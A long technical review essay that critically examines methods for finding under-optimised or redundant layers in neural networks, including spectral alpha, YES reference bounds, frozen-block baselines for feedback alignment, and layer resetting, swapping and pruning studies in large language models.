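*Grokking and Generalization Collapse* states that no traps appeared before the collapse, but its table lists one in each layer when the network was at its best. Prakash and Martin write that average alpha was about 2 at that point, but their table gives 2.9. They also describe a collapse to chance, which would be 10% for ten digits, but the caption to their accuracy curve gives 50%. An alpha of 0.9 suggests a poor fit, since the estimate above cannot fall below 1.

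Alpha also moved in opposite directions in the two experiments. In the digit classifier, it fell below 2 during the collapse. In a small transformer trained on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock), it was already low and rose during the collapse. An engineer watching only for alpha to fall below 2 would have missed the second collapse.

### Unstable fits and different shapes

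Alpha depends heavily on where the tail starts. In one layer of VGG-19, Martin and Hinrichs found two starting points that fitted almost equally well but gave different values of alpha. Alpha is even less reliable for small layers. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 networks to classify digits, each with only ten eigenvalues in its last layer. The average alpha for that layer was 3.8 with a standard error of 0.8, which implies a standard deviation of about 8 between networks, so a single measurement from that layer is almost meaningless.

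The tail may not follow a power law. When Mason-Williams and colleagues pooled the eigenvalues from their 100 networks, other curves fitted every layer significantly better than a power law did. But with up to 51,200 eigenvalues per layer, even a small departure is statistically significant. In GPT-2 Large, a power law with an exponential cut-off was the better fit for 18 of 145 matrices, a plain power law was the better fit for none, and the comparison was inconclusive for the other 127. *Greedy Ordering of Layer Weight Matrices in Transformers Improves Translation* (2023) notes that the version with a cut-off always fits at least as well as the plain one.

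Martin and Hinrichs reply that the tail naturally ends early in finite matrices, and that an earlier study failed to find power laws probably because it did not estimate the exponent and the starting point together. The first reply is reasonable, since alpha can still describe the tail's slope when the tail isn't an exact power law. The second does not apply to the work of Mason-Williams and colleagues, who also chose the starting point that gave the closest fit.

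The fitted alpha can also depend on the shape of the matrix. Martin and Hinrichs generated random matrices with heavy-tailed entries and found that, for much of the range of alpha from 2 to 6, the fitted value depended strongly on the ratio of rows to columns. Two layers with different alphas may therefore differ only in shape. This affects comparisons within a transformer, where attention matrices are often square and feed-forward matrices are not.

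### Good layers with a bad alpha

The layer with the worst alpha is not necessarily faulty, even if average alpha predicts which of several models is best. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested this by altering one layer at a time in their digit classifiers, which averaged 96.8% accuracy. They either reset the layer to its own starting weights or drew new random weights from the same distribution.

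Resetting any of the third to fifth layers to its starting weights lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, yet usually raised alpha far above 6. Giving any layer new random weights lowered accuracy by about 87 points but necessarily produced much the same alphas, because the starting weights and the new ones come from the same distribution. The two sets of weights differ in how the layer's directions line up with those of its neighbours, which the eigenvalues don't measure.

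Larger models gave similar results. Many layers of an image transformer worked well with random weights and an alpha far outside the recommended range, while ResNet-34 often failed when a randomised layer had an alpha within that range. The average correlation between alpha and accuracy was close to zero in both models.

Mason-Williams and colleagues go too far in concluding that alpha is unrelated to performance. A reset layer is untrained, so a high alpha describes it correctly. The experiment shows that the network didn't need that layer to be trained. The resets also changed the network's function. In the third to fifth layers, they raised the error rate from 3.2% to between 4.6% and 5.1%, a large difference for anyone choosing between good models.

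A further experiment, by Mason-Williams and colleagues, is harder to rebut. Any weight matrix can be split into two sets of directions and a list of stretching factors, which determine alpha. They fixed the factors so that alpha stayed at 2–6, 10–12 or 18–20, and trained only the directions. Accuracy was roughly 90% in all three cases. In a related test, they fixed every factor at 1, which gave an alpha of about 100,000, and accuracy still reached 95.5%. Training everything gave 97.5%, and training only the factors gave 37.2%. The factors evidently help, but a network can learn this task well without an alpha between 2 and 6.

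They also found that a network's alpha after training was strongly correlated with its alpha at the start. The alpha values common in published models may therefore partly reflect the usual ways of choosing starting weights. These experiments all used small networks trained on handwritten digits, so the range could still be informative for large models trained in the usual way.

### Learning rates, weight decay and pruning

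*Temperature Balancing, Layer-wise Weight Analysis, and Neural Network Training* (2023) introduced TempBalance, which uses the spectrum to set a learning rate for each layer. *Model Balancing Helps Low-data Training and Fine-tuning* (2024) explains that a layer whose alpha is above the network's average gets a learning rate above the base rate, and a layer whose alpha is below the average gets a lower one. If three layers have alphas of 2, 4 and 6, the first gets a lower rate, the second keeps the base rate and the third gets a higher rate. TempBalance remeasures alpha during training, so the rates change as the layers do.

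*Model Balancing* also proposes a new formula for the rates and reports that it works better than other layer-wise schedules. This supports the schedule, but not necessarily the use of alpha to diagnose layers. A stricter control would shuffle the same learning rates among the layers. The benefit might also come from keeping the layers' learning speeds similar. *Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers* (2026) cites earlier work in which linear networks learned features rapidly when all their layers learned at similar rates, and its own results are consistent with this.

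Other researchers have used spectral measures to set each layer's weight decay, choose which layers to fine-tune, and decide how many weights to prune from each layer of a language model. Wilson and colleagues describe layer-wise training and pruning as two uses of the same ability to find under-trained layers, but the two methods treat those layers in nearly opposite ways. TempBalance trains a layer with a high alpha harder, as if it were under-optimised, whereas pruning treats the layer as redundant and removes more of its weights. Alpha can't distinguish under-optimised layers from redundant ones, because both can have nearly random weights.

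Martin and Hinrichs advise against adding alpha to the training objective as a penalty. Training could most easily produce a heavy-tailed spectrum by making a few individual weights enormous, which would improve alpha without creating the correlations that alpha is supposed to measure.

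## Comparing a trained layer with a separately fitted one

Looking for better weights is a more direct way to find an under-optimised layer than using alpha. Engineers can fit one or more layers separately with a method that takes little compute, then use the fitted version of the network as a reference solution and compare its loss with the original network's.

Suppose the last layer of a network has a single weight. For three examples it receives 1, 2 and 3, and it should output 2, 4 and 7. Training has left the weight at 1.5, so the outputs are 1.5, 3 and 4.5, and the squared errors add up to 7.5. Least squares gives the best weight directly:

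$$w = \frac{1\cdot 2+2\cdot 4+3\cdot 7}{1^2+2^2+3^2} = \frac{31}{14} \approx 2.214$$

With this weight the error is 0.357. Nothing else in the network has changed, so the last layer's trained weight accounts for the gap of 7.143. No choice of that weight can remove the remaining 0.357, but an earlier layer could by outputting 3.5 instead of 3 for the third example, since a weight of 2 would then fit all three. Experimenters fit linear probes in much the same way, but they do it to find out what a layer represents, not how well training has set its weights.

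### The YES bounds

Hidden layers are harder to check because nobody knows what they should output. Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2024), in *Data-Aware Training Quality Monitoring and Certification for Reliable Deep Learning*, got round this by giving every layer the final target. In their simplest baseline, YES-0, the first layer predicts the target from the input, the second predicts it from the first layer's output, and so on:

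$$A_k = Y\,Y_k^{\dagger}, \qquad Y_{k+1} = \phi(A_k Y_k), \qquad Y_1 = X$$

Here $X$ holds the inputs and $Y$ holds the targets, both with one column per example. The nonlinearity is $\phi$, and the pseudoinverse $Y_k^{\dagger}$ gives the least-squares weights $A_k$. This network's loss is called a bound because the best possible network can't have a higher loss.

Extra layers add little to YES-0. In the example, the first fitted layer outputs 2.21, 4.43 and 6.64, and the best weight for a second layer is exactly 1, which leaves those outputs unchanged. With ReLUs, a later layer can improve on the first only if the first ReLU has set some negative predictions to zero. YES-0 is therefore close to a single linear layer, and a deep network that can't beat it has gained very little from its depth.

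The higher bounds use the network's own activations as intermediate targets. To compute YES-1, the program picks one hidden layer, fits the layers up to that point to reproduce its current output, and fits the rest to the final target. It repeats this for every hidden layer and keeps the lowest error. YES-2 uses two intermediate targets, and each higher bound adds one more. A five-layer network has four hidden outputs, which give 15 possible sets of intermediate targets. Trying them all may be unnecessary, since the higher bounds were close to each other in 1,000 repetitions.

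During training, a display shows how the training loss compares with the bounds. It is red while the loss is above all the bounds, yellow while the loss is within their range, and green once the loss is below all of them.

The yellow zone can reveal a problem that isn't visible from the loss curve alone. In one experiment, five-layer fully connected networks learned to remove noise from signals of 20 numbers. The loss reached the green zone with a batch size of 20, but levelled off in the yellow zone with a batch size of 500. An engineer watching only the curve might have thought that training was complete. The loss also levelled off in the yellow zone with a batch size of 20 when the learning rate was 0.0001 instead of 0.001.

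Green is weaker evidence. In a run on another task, the test loss began to rise after about 2,000 epochs, well after the training loss had entered the green zone. Yeganegi and colleagues describe passing the bounds as necessary but not sufficient for optimality. The colours also can't be used to identify a faulty layer, because the baseline replaces every layer at once.

### Fitting a transformer one layer at a time

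A transformer layer has no least-squares formula, so Eamaz, Yeganegi and Soltanalian (2026), in *Trust, but Verify*, fit each one by gradient descent:

1. They freeze the trained model, run a small cache of training text through it, and save every layer's output.
2. They copy the model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, so that the reference starts from the same numbers.
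3. They fit the first reference layer to one of the saved outputs, freeze it, and feed its output to the next reference layer, which they fit in the same way.
4. They fit a new output head, which turns the last layer's activations into next-token predictions, while the reference layers stay frozen.
5. They compute the reference's loss on the original objective and compare it with the model's.

In step 3, reference layer $G_l$ minimises

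$$\sum_{x}\big\|\,G_l(\tilde h_{l-1}(x)) - h_{\pi(l)}(x)\,\big\|^2$$

where $\tilde h$ stands for the reference's activations, $h$ for the saved ones, and $\pi(l)$ for the model layer that serves as the target. A list records the targets. In [3, 3, 3, 4], the first three reference layers all aim at the output of the model's third layer. The direct version for a four-layer model is [1, 2, 3, 4]. If its layers fit well, it reproduces the model except for the new head, so a model that loses to it probably has an under-optimised head, as in the opening example.

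In the first test, Eamaz and colleagues used 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text to compare a small four-layer model with eight two-layer references. The cache held a single batch of 8 passages with 32 tokens each, and every reference layer got six optimisation steps. By epoch 15, the model's training loss was below that of every reference except [1, 4], in which one layer imitates the model's second, third and fourth layers combined. They conclude that the first and last layers dominate. But [1, 4] may have done best because its first layer was easier to fit. That layer only had to match one layer of the same design with the same input, while the other references that aimed at layer 4 had to begin by imitating two or more layers at once.

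Eamaz and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model with 26 layers, while restricting the weights of its feed-forward networks and output head to three values (ternary) or two (one-bit), which makes training more fragile. They compared the ternary runs with references that had only five layers. At the higher of two learning rates, the model needed about 500 epochs to beat six of the eight references. The two exceptions had the targets [1, 2, 26, 26, 26] and [2, 3, 6, 8, 10]. The first stayed close to the model until the end, and Eamaz and colleagues infer from this that the upper layers matter most. The second is evidence against that inference, because none of its targets lies beyond layer 10. At the lower learning rate, two of the three strongest references also had no targets beyond layer 10.

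In the one-bit runs, the references had all 26 layers. After 600 epochs the model had caught up only with the direct reference, and levelled off without beating the stronger ones. At the lower learning rate, the strongest reference used the output of layer 26 as the target for each of its last 23 layers. Eamaz and colleagues conclude that most intermediate layers are redundant and suggest pruning them. I don't think that follows, because the reference still has 26 layers, and layers that share a target can each correct the previous one's errors. Removing layers from the model would be a better test.

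### What the comparison certifies

The bounds are supposed to certify the quality of training, but only losing to a baseline proves anything by itself. If $J$ is the network's loss, $J^*$ the lowest possible loss and $B$ the baseline's loss, then

$$J - J^* \ge J - B$$

In the opening example, the network was at least 7.143 above the optimum. Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) build a stricter method on this inequality in *Training Under Challenge*. They run the reference from the original input, on the same data and objective as the network. The reference has to be a complete model that the network could have become, with the same architecture and numerical precision, so a full-precision reference would prove nothing about a one-bit network. A reference with fewer layers can still qualify if the network is residual and its spare layers can contribute zero.

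The same paper uses a chain of weights like the three-weight network to explain how a procedure that needs so little computation can beat full training. Suppose ten weights all start at 0.1 and should multiply to 1. The gradient for each weight contains the other nine as factors, so its size is about one billionth. If every layer instead gets its own input of 1 and target of 1, its gradient is −0.9, and one step of size 1 sets the weight to exactly 1. This approach requires good intermediate targets. The YES bounds use targets taken from the network under examination.

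Beating the baseline is less impressive when its targets are borrowed. Suppose an earlier layer has failed and sends 1, 1 and 1 to the last layer of the opening example. The last layer's best weight is then 4.33, which gives an error of 12.67. A network with that weight matches its baseline exactly, although the original inputs allow an error of 0.357. Similarly, if a layer has learned to detect a hospital's stamp, a reference fitted to its activations will learn to detect the stamp too.

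The result also depends on which targets the user chooses. Eamaz and colleagues tried eight of the vast number of possible target lists for OpenLLaMA, and a model can turn green because the chosen references are weak. Six steps on 256 tokens are also unlikely to produce a strong reference. Beating the reference is therefore less meaningful, but losing to it still counts against the trained model, provided both models are compared on the full training objective.

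The published curves for transformers show the lowest loss that each reference has reached so far, not its current loss. This is a legitimate way to prove that a better solution exists, because an old model with a lower loss is still a better solution. But it makes the curve less informative about the current state of the layers. If the losses come from small batches, the running minimum also tends to be too low, because it keeps measurements that were low by chance. After 100 noisy measurements of the same quantity, the lowest is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below the average.

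*Training Under Challenge* gives the colours more modest meanings. Red means that a fixed reference still outperforms the network. Yellow means that the network outperforms the reference, but a better alternative is known. Green means only that the network has passed a named set of tests, within a stated tolerance and computing budget. The paper also includes a test that can locate the fault by refitting one block on the full objective while everything else is frozen. If the loss falls, that block was under-optimised.

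Even a thorough set of such tests can find only a small part of the possible improvement. Yeganegi and colleagues checked this on a ResNet-18 that learned to copy another network of the same design. A perfect copy was possible, so the lowest possible loss was zero and the true gap was the current loss. After 40 epochs the gap was 2.96. The best of eight tests, each a single gradient step on one group of weights, reduced the loss by 0.64. Dividing 0.64 by 0.109, a coefficient for how much of the current error the tests could reach, gives an upper limit of 5.8 on the gap. Over five checkpoints, the limit was between 1.7 and 3.0 times the true value. This range is useful, but the check used only 24 images, and the formula assumes that a loss of zero is attainable, which is not true of language models in general.

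### Blocks left at their random starting weights

A simpler baseline leaves some layers at their random starting weights and trains the rest. If the fully trained network performs no better, then training the layers left random in the baseline had no measurable benefit.

The strength of this baseline depends on the architecture. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), a deep convolutional network performed much worse when its first one or two layers were random, and near chance when the first three were. *The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023) froze the random spatial filters of several image networks. ResNet-50 and three others lost 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points of accuracy, while the rest lost at least 16. The four robust networks follow their spatial filters with trainable 1×1 convolutions, which can combine random filters into useful ones. *Reservoir Transformers*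 (2020) reports that language models such as BERT can even benefit from some frozen layers. A fair baseline therefore needs the same architecture as the network under test.

### The audit of feedback alignment

Hao, Wan and Zhai (2026) used such a baseline in *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss* to examine feedback alignment, an alternative to backpropagation. Feedback alignment replaces the later layers' weights in each gradient with fixed random numbers, so the backward pass doesn't need a copy of the forward weights. This makes it more plausible as a model of the brain and possibly easier to build into hardware. A variant, direct feedback alignment, sends the output error straight to each layer through a random matrix.

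Researchers usually judge these methods by accuracy and by the cosine between the method's training signal and the true gradient. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Hao and colleagues trained two-block residual networks on CIFAR-10, using three random seeds. Their baseline, which left the blocks random and trained only the input embedding, the normalisation and the output head, reached 34.9% accuracy.

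| Training method | Accuracy | Average cosine | Difference from frozen blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 60.7% | about 1 | +25.7 points |
| Feedback alignment | 34.5% | 0.48 | −0.4 points |
| Direct feedback alignment | 29.7% | 0.19 | −5.2 points |

Neither alternative made the blocks more useful than the random blocks in the baseline, shown in the last column. That baseline is close to a linear classifier on the pixels, since the random blocks in a similar four-block network changed the activations by only about 20% of their length. Without the baseline for comparison, both alternatives would seem to work, because their accuracies are above the 10% expected from guessing and the cosines are positive.

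The average cosine was misleading partly because the cosine varied widely between layers. In the four-block network, feedback alignment had a cosine of about 0.01 at the first block and 0.95 at the last, while direct feedback alignment had 0.39 at the first and almost zero at the last.

In direct feedback alignment, the true gradient also became too small to compare meaningfully. The training rule favours longer outputs from each block, without limit, and the norm of the residual stream grew from about 100 to 100 million. The final normalisation divides the gradient by the size of the stream, so the gradient shrank to about $10^{-9}$. The software's cosine function keeps its denominator at or above $10^{-8}$, so the result was no longer a true cosine.

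A valid cosine didn't reliably predict accuracy either. When Hao and colleagues added a penalty that kept the stream shorter, the training rule with the highest cosine in the deeper layers (0.68) reached 36.0% accuracy, while another rule with a cosine of 0.32 reached 45.3%.

They recommend three checks. The first flags a run if any block makes the stream more than 50 times longer. The second flags a run if the true gradient at the last layer has a norm below $10^{-7}$. The third flags a run if its accuracy is less than 2 percentage points above the frozen-block baseline. A run fails if the third check flags it or if both of the others do.

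Feedback alignment passed in the four-block network, scoring 40.1% against the baseline's 34.9%. Whether it passes depends on how the baseline's trainable parts are trained. In a later experiment, the frozen-block network reached 35.5% when its embedding was trained with feedback alignment and 38.9% with backpropagation. The fully trained feedback-alignment network scored 40.2%, so it would pass against the first baseline and fail against the second. The first baseline is the better test of whether training the blocks helped, because it differs from the fully trained network only in that its blocks were frozen.

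That experiment also varied how many blocks were trainable, starting from the last. With backpropagation, accuracy rose with every additional block, from 38.9% to 61.7%. With direct feedback alignment, the trained blocks evidently hurt accuracy. Training just the last block lowered it from 34.9% to 24.4%, and training all four brought it back only to 30.1%.

The baseline is informative only if backpropagation can beat it. On an artificial task with random inputs, a frozen network scored 90.8% and one fully trained with backpropagation scored 79.6%, so even a sound training method would have failed the third check. The check also compares test accuracies, which can be lowered by either poor optimisation or overfitting. Hao and colleagues would have to compare training losses, as the YES bounds do, to show that a method had optimised the blocks badly.

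## Removing, swapping and resetting the layers of a trained network

The frozen-block baseline leaves some layers untrained from the start, so the rest of the network can adapt to them. An experimenter can instead alter one layer after training has finished and measure how much worse the network becomes before the other layers adapt. This needs little more than forward passes, so it is practical even for large language models. It is also the most direct test of whether a layer is redundant.

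### Four interventions

Resetting a layer returns it to the weights it had before training. If the network still performs well, its performance didn't depend on what the layer had learned, though it may still depend on having the layer there. Skipping a layer removes its contribution to the residual stream.

Swapping two layers keeps both sets of weights but reverses their order, which tests whether each layer depends on its position. The fourth intervention replaces a layer with the matrix that best predicts its outputs from its inputs, fitted by least squares to values recorded on many examples. Any drop in performance shows how much the network relies on the layer's nonlinear computation.

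A layer can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose two neighbouring residual layers each double the stream by adding a copy of it. Swapping them changes nothing, and a matrix can replace either one perfectly, but skipping one halves the output. If both layers contributed zero before training, resetting one also halves the output.

### Three scores for a whole model

Muhtar and colleagues turn three of these interventions into scores. The causal score uses skipping. Let $h_l$ be the stream that enters layer $l$, and $\bar h_l$ the same stream when the program skips an earlier layer $s$. The effect of $s$ on layer $l$ is the relative change in layer $l$'s contribution:

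$$C(s,l) = \frac{\|(h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1}-h_l\|}$$

For a model with $N$ layers, numbered from 0, the causal score averages these effects and divides by $\sqrt N$:

$$S_{\text{causal}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=0}^{N-2}\frac{1}{N-s-1}\sum_{l=s+1}^{N-1}C(s,l)$$

The published sum also includes the last layer, where the formula would divide by zero. The factor $1/\sqrt N$ is supposed to correct for depth, but it makes a 32-layer model score 39% lower than a 12-layer model with the same average effect.

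The permutation score uses swapping. If $\mathcal L(M)$ is the model's loss, each pair of layers gets

$$P(l_1,l_2) = \frac{|\mathcal L(M)-\mathcal L(M_{\text{swap}(l_1,l_2)})|}{|\mathcal L(M)|}, \qquad S_{\text{permutation}} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{l_1<l_2}P(l_1,l_2)$$

A low score means that the layers are interchangeable. The network can still need them all, as it needs both of the interchangeable doubling layers, although Muhtar and colleagues take a low score as a sign of redundancy. The score also depends on the network's depth. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* that swapping single layers does little harm except near the input. Pairs that include the first layer make up 17% of all pairs in a 12-layer model but only 6% in a 32-layer one, so a few very harmful swaps raise the average less in the deeper model.

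The usefulness score is the share of layers for which the linear replacement raises the loss by more than 10%:

$$S_{\text{useful}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l}\mathbb 1\!\left[\frac{\mathcal L(M_l^{\text{linear}})}{\mathcal L(M)} > 1.1\right]$$

Here $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold is high. Muhtar and colleagues' 32-layer model has a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 13.47, and 18 of its layers count as useful. A layer would not count if replacing it raised the perplexity to 17, although few developers would accept such an increase.

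All three scores were reportedly lower in deeper models. Some of the drop in the causal and permutation scores may come from the formulas used to calculate them.

### Critical and robust layers

Zhang, Bengio and Singer's *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) made resetting a standard test. They called a layer critical if resetting it ruined the network's predictions, and "ambient", or robust, if resetting it made almost no difference. They set no numerical threshold because the contrast was usually obvious.

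In a fully connected network with three hidden layers that classified handwritten digits, only the first layer was critical. The others could be reset to their own starting weights with little loss of accuracy, but giving any layer new random weights reduced accuracy to chance. How far a layer's weights moved during training did not clearly predict whether it was robust. Wider networks had more robust upper layers, and the effect was weaker on a harder task. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a large network trained on an easy task uses only part of its capacity.

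In VGG networks the critical layers were also near the input, but in residual networks they were spread out. The first block of each stage in a residual network changes the size of the representation, so it has no plain identity connection. Many of the other blocks tolerated even new random weights, probably because the residual stream carried most of the signal past them. In the smaller residual networks, more of these blocks were critical on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

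Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the network needed these other blocks at all. They trained new networks in which every block except the first of each stage stayed at its random starting weights, and others without those blocks. The table gives error rates on test images:

| Network and data | Trained normally | One block reset (average) | Blocks frozen before training | Blocks removed before training |
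|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.4% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 8.7% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.7% | 38.5% | 44.4% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.7% | 32.4% | 35.8% | 41.5% |

The last column is the same for both depths because the same small network remains after the removal. On CIFAR-10, the extra blocks added less than one percentage point of accuracy. On ImageNet, resetting one block of ResNet-152 lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average, but leaving out all the extra blocks lowered it by almost 10.

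A network can therefore fail when its robust layers are all reset together, even though it tolerates resetting any one of them. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the robust blocks of a trained ResNet-152 at once, it performed badly, although they could reset about half by choosing carefully. This also explains an apparent conflict in the results for VGG, whose upper layers can be reset individually with little harm, but whose accuracy fell substantially when Masarczyk and colleagues reset a whole tunnel.

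The main experiments left out batch normalisation and weight decay, so the ImageNet networks were much less accurate than usual. Adding both lowers ResNet-152's error from 31.9% to 22.6%. Zhang and colleagues repeated the resets on some networks trained with both and still found a clear division between critical and robust layers.

### Removing up to half of a language model

In language models, the best-known evidence for redundant layers comes from Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. To remove $n$ consecutive layers, they looked for the block that changed the direction of the stream least. For the last token of a text, they measured the angle between the stream entering layer $l$ and the stream entering layer $l+n$:

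$$d(x_l,x_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x_l\cdot x_{l+n}}{\|x_l\|\,\|x_{l+n}\|}\right)$$

The distance is 0 if the directions match and 0.5 if they are perpendicular. They averaged this distance over many texts, removed the block with the smallest average, and connected the layers on either side. They then "healed" the model by fine-tuning a small set of added weights on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

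They tested the pruned models mainly on MMLU, a set of four-option questions on many subjects. Accuracy stayed nearly flat at first, then dropped suddenly to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came after they removed 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in models from the Qwen family. The headline figure of about half therefore applies only to the Llama 2 family.

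Even after healing, however, the loss on new web text rose steadily with the number of layers removed. Any amount of pruning also made Llama 2 70B worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the early layers store most of the knowledge while the deeper ones matter for reasoning.

### Choosing which layers to remove

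Gromov and colleagues' method assumes that a layer is safe to remove if it barely changes the direction of the residual stream. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) proves, however, that a layer can have an arbitrarily low relevance score by cosine similarity and still have a large effect on performance. For example, layer 16 of the language model OLMo had a very low score, but removing it badly hurt performance because later layers amplified a small initial change.

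Across three models and ten datasets, the score was wrong about a layer's relevance in 93.8% of cases. The comparison ranks 28 layers by the score and by the accuracy lost when each is removed. The standard is harsh if a layer placed just one rank too high counts as an error. The OLMo example is better evidence that a small change in direction can be important.

The choice of which layers to remove can also depend on the intervention used to test them. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared swapping two layers with replacement, which copies one layer's weights over another's, so that one computation runs twice and the other is lost. It measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities match and grows as they differ. Swapping generally did less damage, as one would expect, since both layers still run.

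Garcia then used each test to choose layers for removal. In Qwen3-8B, removing the layers chosen by replacement raised perplexity several times as much as removing those chosen by swapping. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two increases were about the same. Representation similarity, measured by CKA, was a poor guide in the Qwen model. Removing the layer it chose raised perplexity by 9.6%, compared with 2.5% for the layer chosen by swapping. With three layers removed, the increases were 24.3% and 10.2%. This is a preprint by one independent researcher and compares only a few models, but it is a good reason to measure the effect of removal directly before relying on another test.

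Swapping single layers can also make layer order seem less important than it is. In Kapl and colleagues' ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model, swapping larger blocks of layers did more harm than swapping single layers. A model may tolerate swaps between neighbouring layers but not between its early, middle and late parts.

### What the second half of a language model does

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, investigated what the removable layers do. They studied the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families and ran most of the main experiments on Llama 3.1 70B. Many of the main results come from only ten randomly chosen GSM8K problems.

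The norm of each layer's contribution, divided by the norm of the residual stream, was fairly steady through the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. According to the simple theory of Pre-LN, this ratio should decline gradually with depth, so the theory does not explain the sudden drop.

The direction of the contributions changed at the same depth. In most of the first half of the network, they tended to point against the residual stream, which reduces what is already there, while in the second half they tended to point along it. Csordás and colleagues interpret this as a change from erasing features to strengthening them. They acknowledge that the cosine similarity would not reveal a new feature if the layer erased another in the same step.

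The skipping experiments used the same relative change as $C(s,l)$, but took the maximum over all tokens and problems. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the contributions of the layers after it, but changed the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The late layers evidently do important work, but mostly without building on one another.

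In a second version of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. If the layer had computed an intermediate result that the model needed later, skipping it would disrupt those tokens. Skipping layers in the first half of the network often did this, while skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few near the output.

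Taking the maximum makes these low values more convincing, because a single later token that depended heavily on a late layer would have raised them. But ten problems of one type can't show how the model processes other kinds of text.

Predictions read from the residual stream with the logit lens began to approach the final prediction at about the depth where the layers stopped affecting future tokens. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mainly refines the probabilities for the next token. The logit lens can be unreliable at earlier layers, but Kapl and colleagues found something similar with the tuned lens. On simple variable-assignment problems, their ordinary model almost reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while in models grown in depth during training, accuracy kept rising up to the last layer.

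The drop in contribution was weaker in the Qwen 3 models than in Llama, and Qwen 3 32B used all its layers. Its early layers contributed less than its late ones, so a developer who assumed that the first half always contributes most would have misjudged it. The early layers seemed to work independently until around layer 40, when the model began to combine information from earlier tokens. Like the other models, it had late layers with little effect on future predictions.

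### Harder problems and deeper models

A transformer passes each token through its layers once, so if one step of a calculation depends on another, it has to happen in a later layer, unless the model writes the intermediate results down. Csordás and colleagues therefore expected harder problems to use more of the model's depth.

To check individual problems, researchers replaced one token's activations at a chosen layer with an average and measured how much the answer changed. This shows how deep into the network the model still needs information from that token. In an arithmetic problem, the model needed all the numbers until about the middle layer, including those for later steps. If it had solved the steps in order, it would have needed the numbers for later steps in deeper layers too.

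They also summarised each layer's influence on future tokens, $e_l$, in a depth score:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

If three layers have influences of 1, 1 and 2, the score is $(1+2+6)/4 = 2.25$. The score did not rise with the number of facts the model had to chain together to answer a question, or with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems. Each difficulty level had 20 examples.

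The flat score is evidence against the network using more depth for harder problems, but it measures only influence on future tokens, so it would miss a late layer that performed an extra step for the current token. A problem's official difficulty is also only a rough measure of how many dependent steps it needs.

The transformer design doesn't seem to prevent deeper computation. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, the models used more layers for later steps in the few examples they examined. The effect was stronger in a design that reuses the same layers. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model on the same kind of arithmetic made little difference to how it handled individual problems, even though average measurements suggested deeper computation.

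Finally, they compared two language models of different depth, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Qwen 2.5 14B. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they fitted a linear map from the smaller model's activations to the larger model's. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, so a layer a third of the way up one model matched a layer about a third of the way up the other. They concluded that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

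The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Both models start from the input token and end with a prediction of the next one, so some correspondence by relative depth is likely regardless of what the middle layers compute. Even the best match may be poor, and a large model could compute something new in directions that add little to the prediction error. Fitting the maps took 80 GPU-days, and Csordás and colleagues note that the result rests on a single pair of models.

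Extra depth seems to help overall. Among 132 publicly available models, those with more layers performed better, even after accounting for width. This gain could come from small refinements or from new kinds of computation.

### Effective depth across sizes, training and tasks

In December 2025, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to 12 models based on Qwen 2.5. They defined effective depth in three ways: the layer where contributions switch from opposing the stream to reinforcing it, the layer where the logit lens's KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the layer where its top five tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 0.3. They divided each by the total number of layers. The four base models gave these ratios on GSM8K:

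| Model | Layers | Change of direction | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the proportion of effective layers is roughly constant across model sizes, so larger models have more effective layers but also more ineffective ones. However, the two lens measures rise slightly with size, and the four models have only three depths among them. The results also depend more on the measure than on the model. For example, about a third of the 14B model's layers come after the effective part by one measure, but only 4% do by another.

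They also compared the base models with versions trained on long written reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. These versions are much better at complex problems, but their effective depth was no greater. This is plausible because a model that writes out its reasoning can make more passes through the same layers instead of doing more in each pass. Effective depth also did not rise consistently from HellaSwag to GSM8K to AIME, a difficult mathematics contest.

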